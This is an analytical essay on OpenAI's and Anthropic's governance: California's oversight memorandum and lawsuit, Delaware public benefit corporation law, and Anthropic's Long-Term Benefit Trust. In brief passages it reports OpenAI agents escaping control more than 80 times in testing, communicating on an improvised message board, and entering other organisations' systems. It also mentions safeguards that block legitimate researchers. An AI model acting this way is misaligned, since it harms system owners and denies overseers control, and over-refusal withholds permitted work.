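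The committee also seems short of staff. In September the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to support its oversight of the Group. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, testified at the trial that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That view may help explain why the Foundation's known hires work mostly on grants.

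OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment. These organisations specialise in testing or studying AI models, so they could give the committee expertise it lacks, but the memorandum does not require their work.

### The OpenAI Report Card

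In October 2026 a group of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on what the law and the memorandum require. The critics mention a letter they sent Bonta that May, which suggests they are EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups that wrote to him the same month. The coalition wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets.

The verdict on nonprofit control and board governance is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. The verdict on AI safety is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

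The critics' verdict on OpenAI's governance is mostly sound. It rests on the number of directors who sit on both boards, which anyone can check, and on court documents about directors' investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Their claim that Christiano's appointment was a last-minute public relations move is less well supported. The appointment came at a convenient time, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record, but it was made seven weeks before the deadline.

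The safety verdict has other problems. The claim that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission relies on the wording of its tax return, which does not define the charity's legal purpose. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on keeping its mission unchanged. The report card's summary also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the detailed section spreads the closures over roughly two years, about twice as long as the agreements had existed.

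Closing a safety team would not in itself break the memorandum, which has no clause on how OpenAI organises its staff. Paragraph 13 makes the Group responsible for proper staffing and does not single out the committee, so the critics are also wrong to write that the Foundation must properly staff the committee.

The critics write at the start of their report card that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. The report card is a useful collection of evidence, much of it from court filings and news reports, but OpenAI could have kept every specific promise in the memorandum and still received a poor grade.

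### From private meetings to a subpoena

By July 2026, senior people from the Group should have had two or three of their quarterly meetings with Bonta's office. In May, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance at the time. It is not known whether anyone mentioned it to Bonta's office.

Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico story, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened a formal investigation in early September. On September 30 he announced a subpoena in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other incidents and risks involving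 OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information.

Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the cybersecurity site CyberScoop, quotes his complaint that the company had answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

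OpenAI disputes the general picture. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to its published technical and independent reports, and said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. His remarks in the article do not address the charge about the subpoenas. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold internal messages that an investigator has asked for.

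OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These self-reported incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about them.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Prosecutors often make such appeals, but this one came from an official who already had a contractual right to regular meetings, an investigation under way and the power to issue subpoenas.

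### The legal basis of California's lawsuit

According to press accounts, Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

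IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times do not mention a claim under charity law or for breach of the memorandum, but the complaint could still involve either. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices in general, so a complaint could use it to raise a breach of charity law, and Bonta could cite the memorandum as one of the safety promises that OpenAI allegedly broke. He sued in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but he might well have sued there anyway because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

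Bonta's first lawsuit against OpenAI since the restructuring makes two claims. If the complaint relies on neither charity law nor the memorandum, he could have brought the same claims against a developer with no charity and no agreement with the state. If it does cite the memorandum, a court may have to decide for the first time what some of the memorandum's terms mean.

Bonta has practical reasons to prefer consumer law. To show that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its public statements with what happened, whereas proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require evidence of what directors considered in private meetings. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties, which the memorandum does not.

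Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both the Foundation and the Group, the penalties could total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person OpenAI misled. Any share the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is also responsible for protecting. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he seeks a court order to change how it tests models. The order could matter most, because it could give a judge the kind of control over safety practices that the memorandum leaves to the committee.

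Months earlier, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had given Bonta a charity-law argument in a letter that ArcaMax quotes. The coalition argued that shares Altman and others held in Cerebras, a supplier to OpenAI, triggered section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity must approve a transaction that benefits its own directors. The argument faces obstacles because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and the business was presumably the party that bought from Cerebras. Press accounts of the November lawsuit do not mention the issue.

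No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

### Delaware and the other states

Not For Private Gain reviewed both states' terms in September and recorded no step by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to enforce Delaware's. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls California's case the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, so Delaware had not sued over them by mid-November. Jennings may have pressed OpenAI in private. Her position could become more important if anyone brings a case about the Foundation directors' duties, because Delaware law defines those duties.

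States without such an agreement have been at least as active in public. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. Later that month, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company and that New York had demanded records on advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm they attributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

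The Hugging Face attack led to further demands on OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint letter from 15 states on 3 August. Three weeks later, Alabama issued its own subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California announced its subpoena more than a month after Alabama issued its own, even though California had the memorandum.

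Separately, ten attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI about safety incidents. It sent a similar demand to Anthropic, which has no parent charity and no agreement like OpenAI's with any state.

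## What Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report

Anthropic has no parent charity for attorneys general to supervise, so the main law behind its public purpose is Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs), which also governs OpenAI Group. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Of the eight short sections in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (361 to 368), only section 366 requires a company to report what it has achieved.

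### The stated public benefit

Under section 362, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. A company chooses its own benefit, and no official has to judge whether it is ambitious enough. Warby Parker, for example, chose access to products and services that promote eye health.

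Anthropic's original certificate, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity", which was still the wording in May 2026. Willison (2026) found the older certificates in an online folder shared by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained them from the State of Delaware.

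OpenAI Group's certificate, dated 28 October 2025, repeats the charity's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. According to CNA, the certificate mentions conducting or funding AI research as ways to achieve this.

Anthropic's purpose is the activity that earns the company its money, so a critic who wanted to show that Anthropic had abandoned its purpose would have to argue about the word "responsibly". OpenAI Group's purpose is a result, which the company could in principle promote by paying other people to do research or by keeping a product off the market. Neither purpose includes a measure of success, so each company's board has to supply one in the biennial statement.

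### The biennial statement

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the benefit and those interests;
2. the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress;
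3. objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The board has a lot of freedom in choosing the standards it reports against. Suppose an AI developer's objective is to release its models safely. One board might report that outside experts tested six out of ten models before release. Another might report that its staff published a record number of safety papers. Both boards would have given objective facts based on their own standards, but only the first would have told stockholders anything about releases.

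The statement must also cover people the company affects, whether or not they benefit. For an AI developer, these could include workers whose jobs its products automate and owners of computer systems that its models break into.

Only stockholders have a right to the statement. The company does not have to publish it or send it to a state agency, and CNA notes that the law does not require an independent audit of whether a PBC fulfills its mission. The PBC sections set no penalty for a late or empty statement. A company's certificate or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of a third-party standard or certification, but a company that publishes without such a requirement can stop at any time.

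How private the statement is in practice depends on who owns the shares. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day on the Nasdaq, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Anyone who buys one share and keeps it is entitled to the next statement, so it would be hard to keep the statement from the press.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI Group have published

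Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) was out by 21 October, five days before the company made its prospectus public. Anthropic plans to publish one every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. According to its president, Daniela Amodei, the report explains how the company defines success against its charter and gives proof of its progress. Section 366 requires something similar, so Anthropic may intend the report to also serve as its statutory statement, but it could send stockholders a separate one.

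Anthropic organises the report around five goals, which it calls pillars:

- the technical problems of AI safety are solved;
- AI safety is a universal practice, backed by law;
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability;
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing;
- everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These goals are so broad that no single company could achieve them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic controls some outcomes directly and needs partners for others. That distinction is fair, but it also gives the company a ready explanation for almost any shortfall.

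Many of the facts in Amodei's foreword are examples of how useful Claude has been. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits if the figures are right. But a reader would also need to know how often people used Claude to cause harm before deciding whether the company had served humanity overall.

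Anthropic does admit to some problems. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes a passage from the 20-page report in which the company concedes that its safeguards still block many legitimate researchers, and that checking a researcher's credentials can take days or weeks. This matters to the researchers, but a safety-minded company can admit it comfortably because the fault is too much caution.

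Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so on a plain reading of the law its stockholders should have received at least two earlier statements, one by 2023 and another by 2025. None appears to be public, but the company did not have to publish them, so this is not evidence of a breach.

OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025 and should owe its stockholders a first statement by October 2027. It had not published one by early December 2026. It also promised the attorneys general that it would report publicly every year, which is a separate and stricter obligation.

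### The annual reports that other states require

Most other states with such laws call these companies benefit corporations and generally based their laws on model legislation promoted by B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies B Corps. The model law gives boards much less freedom than Delaware's does over what they report and to whom, although individual states have changed some details.

| | Delaware PBC law | Model benefit corporation law |
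|---|---|---|
| Required benefit | One or more specific benefits of the company's choice | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
| Frequency of report | At least every two years | Every year |
| Who receives it | Stockholders | Stockholders and the public |
| Standard for judging performance | The board's own | A third party's |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
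| Lawsuits by people the company harms | Not allowed under this law | Not allowed under this law, unless the company's articles permit them |
| Vote needed to leave | A majority of the stock, unless the certificate requires more | Two-thirds |

Under the model law, a company normally has 120 days after its financial year ends to send out the report. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year would have owed its 2025 report by the end of April 2026. California has a law of this type, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters there, follow Delaware's rules because they incorporated in Delaware.

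A third-party standard would make it harder for a board to pick flattering measures, but the public might still learn little about AI safety. B Lab's certification covers social and environmental practices in general, so an AI developer could do well on energy use and employee benefits without revealing whether it had ever delayed a dangerous model.

### The balancing duty and its protections

Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the corporation, and the public benefit. It does not rank the three or specify how much weight each should get.

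The same section protects directors from most lawsuits over how they balance these interests. Under the PBC provisions, directors owe no duty to members of the public. If Claude takes over someone's job, Anthropic's board should weigh that person's interests, but it owes the person nothing if it weighs them badly.

Directors have duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The law treats a balancing decision as meeting those duties if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. For example, a board might read worrying safety results for a new model, discuss them for an afternoon and release the model because a competitor is about to launch. If no director had a conflict of interest, a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person would have approved of the decision.

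Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a director with $1 billion in shares can, for example, vote on whether to delay a profitable product.

Section 365 also limits what a successful plaintiff could win. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty. A Delaware company's certificate can excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. At a company with such a clause, a plaintiff who proved that the directors had failed to balance might therefore get a court order but no money from them.

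Anthropic describes these protections in its prospectus and warns investors that the board may not resolve conflicts in stockholders' favour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page prospectus, but says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

Warnings like these are normal in a prospectus, because investors can sue over material false statements in it. They make the document more candid than a typical public benefit report, and it also contains fewer promises. Stockholders who later complain that the company spent too much on safety or did too little for humanity will have been warned.

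Anthropic's filings include a promise that is easier to check, a pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, as Boston 25 News reports. That stock would be worth roughly $75 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The balancing duty does not require the company to give anything.

### The first Delaware ruling

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) notes that until July 2026 there was almost no case law under the PBC statute on what directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes. The first ruling came in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a dispute about the lender MPower Financing.

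MPower is a PBC that finances international students. It ran short of cash in early 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and its board approved a rescue financing. Stockholders sued the special committee of directors for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding that breach, according to Fenwick. The main legal question was whether the case fell under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision that requires directors who are selling control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders.

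On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that a PBC's directors do not have that duty. According to Cooley (2026), he reasoned that section 365 obliges directors to balance several interests, so a court cannot judge them by a standard based only on price. He dismissed the claims because the directors' decision met the statute's test of being informed and disinterested.

Cook left open whether a court might examine the sale of a PBC more closely, under a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". A judge applying it would ask whether the directors had balanced the different interests reasonably. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* says Cook thought the MPower committee's process would have passed this test.

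The stockholders who sued in this case thought the directors had done too little for them. No known Delaware ruling has held directors liable for doing too little for the public benefit, so it is unclear what a board would have to do to lose a case on those grounds.

### Does the balancing duty constrain anyone?

Critics say that a duty to balance three unranked interests hardly constrains directors, because almost any decision serves at least one of them. Anthropic's directors would be equally safe in court whether they released a risky model, citing revenue or the diseases it might help cure, or held it back, citing public safety.

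Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley often sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Such directors could easily meet the legal test, because they would be informed and have no conflict of interest, and still be wrong about whether their work benefits the public.

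The usual defense of PBC status is that it protects directors who put safety first, and the MPower ruling has strengthened this argument. Suppose Anthropic's directors decided to sell the company, and the higher of two bids came from a buyer who planned to close its safety teams. At an ordinary company, *Revlon* would push directors toward the higher bid. PBC directors "can and must" consider other interests too, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), so they could accept the lower one.

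The protection adds less for everyday decisions, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion. They could defend delaying a dangerous model by six months as good for the company's reputation and long-term profits. PBC status helps most when the safe choice would clearly cost stockholders money even in the long run. Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

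It is hard to predict how Anthropic would do on that test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless its competitors do too. Under section 365, Anthropic's directors may take that position or choose to slow development alone.

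The critics are therefore right that the statute cannot make a reluctant board cautious. It does give directors who choose caution a useful extra defence against their own stockholders, but the result depends on who the directors are.

Section 365 requires every PBC's board to balance all three interests. OpenAI Group has a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, which must be based only on the mission. No court appears to have decided whether a certificate can remove one of the three interests.

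### Who may sue

Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing greatly changed this threshold. A funding round announced on 28 May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, so 2% of it was worth $19.3 billion. A co-founder would probably have needed other stockholders' help to reach that amount, because the seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, an average of 1.4% each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon and Google held enough stock to sue, but they also sell Anthropic computing power and would have had little reason to.

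At the closing price on 19 November, about 20,600 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company, were enough to meet the threshold. Many pension funds could easily meet it, and smaller investors can pool their shares to reach it.

OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so the 2% rule still applies to it. A plaintiff would need about $17 billion of stock at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

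Anthropic's new stockholders would face other obstacles. In a derivative suit, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so someone who first bought stock in November 2026 could not bring one over a model release from that summer. The plaintiff must also ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless, and would still have to overcome the protections in section 365.

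Someone who owns no shares cannot sue under this law, even if the company's AI system injures them, although they may have a claim for negligence or under consumer law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not sue over how directors balance competing interests either, because it holds only one share.

The OpenAI Foundation owns enough of OpenAI Group to sue. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to bring a suit against themselves.

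Section 367 mentions only the balancing duty. A stockholder who never received a biennial statement could therefore argue that the 2% threshold does not apply to a lawsuit demanding one.

### How a company stops being a PBC

A PBC can become an ordinary company by removing the public benefit from its certificate. Delaware used to make this difficult. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) covered the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. At that time, holders of two-thirds of the stock had to approve before a company could become a PBC or stop being one.

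Delaware's legislators repealed the special vote in 2020. Once the board has proposed the change, an ordinary majority of the stock is now enough in most cases. The legislators also provided that, by default, a director with no conflict of interest does not breach the duty of loyalty by failing to balance the required interests. They extended the ownership threshold in section 367 from derivative suits to lawsuits of every kind.

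These changes made PBC status more attractive to large companies. Etsy, the online marketplace, had decided in 2017 not to convert, partly because of legal uncertainty. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, converted in 2021, the year after the amendments. But the amendments also made the commitment easier to abandon, because a majority can now drop a public purpose as well as adopt one.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group have added their own barriers to changing their missions. Anthropic's co-founders control a majority of the general vote, but the board would normally have to propose any amendment first, and the trust elects at least three of the board's seven directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's prospectus also says directors must keep following the public benefit provisions even if the trust's special share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission.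 OpenAI Group can change its mission only with the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

The remaining part of section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock, the usual form for a Delaware charity, from merging with a PBC. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group therefore could not simply combine into one company.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already given up a similar status. It was founded in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, so Nevada's law applied to it and not Delaware's. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its founding mission. The change was on file with the state for more than a year before the press noticed it.

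## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough by itself. When it introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it explained that the law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public's interests against profit but does not make them answer to the public. Stockholders elect an ordinary PBC's board, so directors who keep giving up revenue for safety can expect to lose their seats. Anthropic designed the Trust so that people with no money at stake would choose most of its directors.

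### Who can enforce a purpose trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. If its purpose is charitable, the attorney general can act for the public. Otherwise nobody can, which is why courts traditionally refused to recognise most non-charitable purpose trusts. Delaware allows them under title 12, section 3556 of its code. Under the usual rule, the trust document names someone to enforce the purpose, and a court can appoint someone if the document doesn't.

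Anthropic's trust agreement gives this power to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The required stake and holding period are not public. The best-informed public account of the design is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, a Yale law professor and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They disclose that they were Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is not independent.

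The only parties known to have a right to enforce the trust are therefore the company and its investors, whom the trust is supposed to restrain. A large investor would have little reason to sue the trustees for being too lenient but might well sue them for being too strict. The trustees have to use their powers to help Anthropic combine profit with its mission, and an investor could argue that they had neglected profit.

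Delaware's attorney general, who supervises the OpenAI Foundation, probably has no comparable role over Anthropic's trust. She would have one if the trust were charitable, but a purpose that includes making a profit is hard to classify as charitable. Customers, employees without shares and people harmed by Claude also have no known right to enforce the trust.

### One Class T share

The trust's power comes from its single Class T share, which elects and removes the Class T directors. Until September 2026 the trust held 1,000 of these shares. According to loops, Anthropic then merged them into one, which would not have changed the trust's powers.

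Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stockholders cannot vote a trustee out in the ordinary way, and the trustees do not answer to any outside group.

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years, in stages that depended on time and fundraising. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the last stage was to begin by 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, if that came first.

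The second condition was probably met first, by a wide margin. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone. If the board had made its determination that month, the trust could have elected a majority by the end of January 2025. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until 14 April 2026. Public sources don't show whether the board made the determination later or the trustees were slow to use a right they already had.

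### The trustees and their directors

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, named only three trustees in a 2026 forum comment: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. The table lists everyone known to have served.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still chair in October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
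| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | By Kingston's 2026 comment |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | By Kingston's 2026 comment |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | On Kingston's list |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | Not on Kingston's list |
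| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | 2026 | On Kingston's list |

When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it quoted Shah on the value of his background in law, governance and international affairs. It is unclear why Cuéllar is missing from Kingston's list. If the list was complete, the trust was two short of its intended five trustees. Kingston wonders whether investors had used their power to change the trust's size, but there is no evidence that they did.

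Christiano left the trust to work for the US government. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, so he has now served on the bodies meant to keep Anthropic and OpenAI to their missions.

The trust's record of electing directors is short:

| Director | Background | Appointment announced | Elected by the trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Software executive | May 2024 (left 22 May 2026) | Yes |
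| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Yes |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | 13 February 2026 | Probably |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Yes |

Liddell's row is uncertain because Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced his appointment. When Narasimhan joined two months later, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. A majority of the seven-member board required four such directors, but only three had been publicly identified. Kingston first took the fourth to be Liddell, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president. If Kingston's later view is right, the independent majority included a founder. By elimination, loops assigns the seat to Liddell.

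The majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, which loops attributes to a presumed conflict of interest. His seat was still vacant on 7 October. His departure left six directors, at most three of them chosen by the trust. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

The Trust exists to elect directors, but it left a seat empty during the four and a half months when Anthropic drafted the prospectus for its listing, including the new share that gives its founders a majority of the general vote. The trustees may have approved of this change in control, but it was an unfortunate time for a vacancy.

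### What outsiders knew, and when

Anthropic's 2023 announcement outlined the purpose trust, the Class T share and the trust's staged powers, and named the trustees. It also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust's powers grew, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

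The next details, the $6 billion trigger and the 2027 date, came from certificates of incorporation that AI safety researchers obtained from the State of Delaware. In the version that loops read in October 2026, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and supermajorities of several classes of stock approved. The certificate contained no way around the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the failsafe had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

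That certificate also referred to a separate voting agreement, and the trust was apparently a party to it. The agreement was unpublished too, and loops points out that it could require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways.

The founders' new share became public through leaks. The Information reported some details in September 2026. On 28 September, Reuters described a copy of the draft prospectus it had seen, in a story The Straits Times published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. By then the SEC had been reviewing drafts for almost four months. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports five confidential amendments between the first draft and the public filing.

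The public prospectus of 26 October was the first official account of the whole structure. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, mainly to fill in financial figures. Trading began on 19 November, so ordinary investors had 24 days to study the arrangements, which could last for decades.

It is unclear whether the trust agreement is now public. It was unpublished on 7 October, when loops urged Anthropic to release it and guessed that the listing might force it to. The SEC requires companies to file their charters and material contracts as exhibits to a registration statement, so the agreement could be among them. Press accounts of the prospectus describe the trust's powers but do not mention or quote the agreement. The first place to check is the exhibit index of the 2 November amendment.

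### The founders' share

The prospectus names seven members of the co-founders' company, Founder LLC: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who is also often described as a co-founder, is not a member. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute Founder LLC's 50.1% of the general vote.

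Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can control it. If one founder leaves, the remaining six could split evenly and deadlock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Class F votes would then generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote. A deadlock among the founders would therefore, in effect, leave the decision to the other stockholders.

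The founders also have a large financial stake in the company, while the trustees have none. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings at the end of September, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, or roughly $20 billion each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

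Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock should not be confused with OpenAI's Class N stock, which controls OpenAI Group.

These arrangements are now in force. Anthropic allocated up to 20% of the offered shares to retail investors, Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The founders must generally hold their shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal, so they cannot quickly sell if they disagree with the trust.

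### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, the main concern was the investors. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but stressed that a supermajority of investors could terminate it, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

The prospectus appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to do so if the employees join them. The employees would vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for matters like this. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity.

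The design makes some sense because people who have given away their shares gain less from a profitable but reckless decision, so they may be better judges of whether the trust has gone wrong. But they also work for the founders and may admire them, so they may side with the founders in a dispute. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman against the board that dismissed him.

Press accounts do not give the vote required for an override, the subjects it covers or the procedure. It is also unclear whether the older failsafe survives alongside the new one. If it does, and if it counts general votes, the Class F share has greatly changed who can use it. For example, if an override needed 75% of the vote, the founders would supply 50.1 points and need about half of the Class A votes. All other stockholders together would have only 49.9%, so they could not reach 75% without the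 founders.

Public investors could not then remove the trust against the founders' wishes. This would protect the mission from short-term shareholders, which was one of Anthropic's original aims, but it would not protect the mission from the founders.

### A disputed release

Suppose the board approves the release of a powerful new model, and the directors appointed by the trust vote for it. The trustees think the safety tests were inadequate and want to replace those directors, but the founders object.

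The trustees can remove three directors and elect three others without anyone else's approval. The founders cannot block this, because their Class F share carries no vote on the trust's seats. The new directors owe their duties, including the balancing duty, to the company and its stockholders, so the trustees cannot give them orders and can only choose people whose judgement they trust.

If all three newcomers favour a delay, they have three votes out of seven. The outcome then depends on the fourth seat, which the trust cannot fill or empty without the consent of the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. According to a Reuters story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board.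 That exemption allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee.

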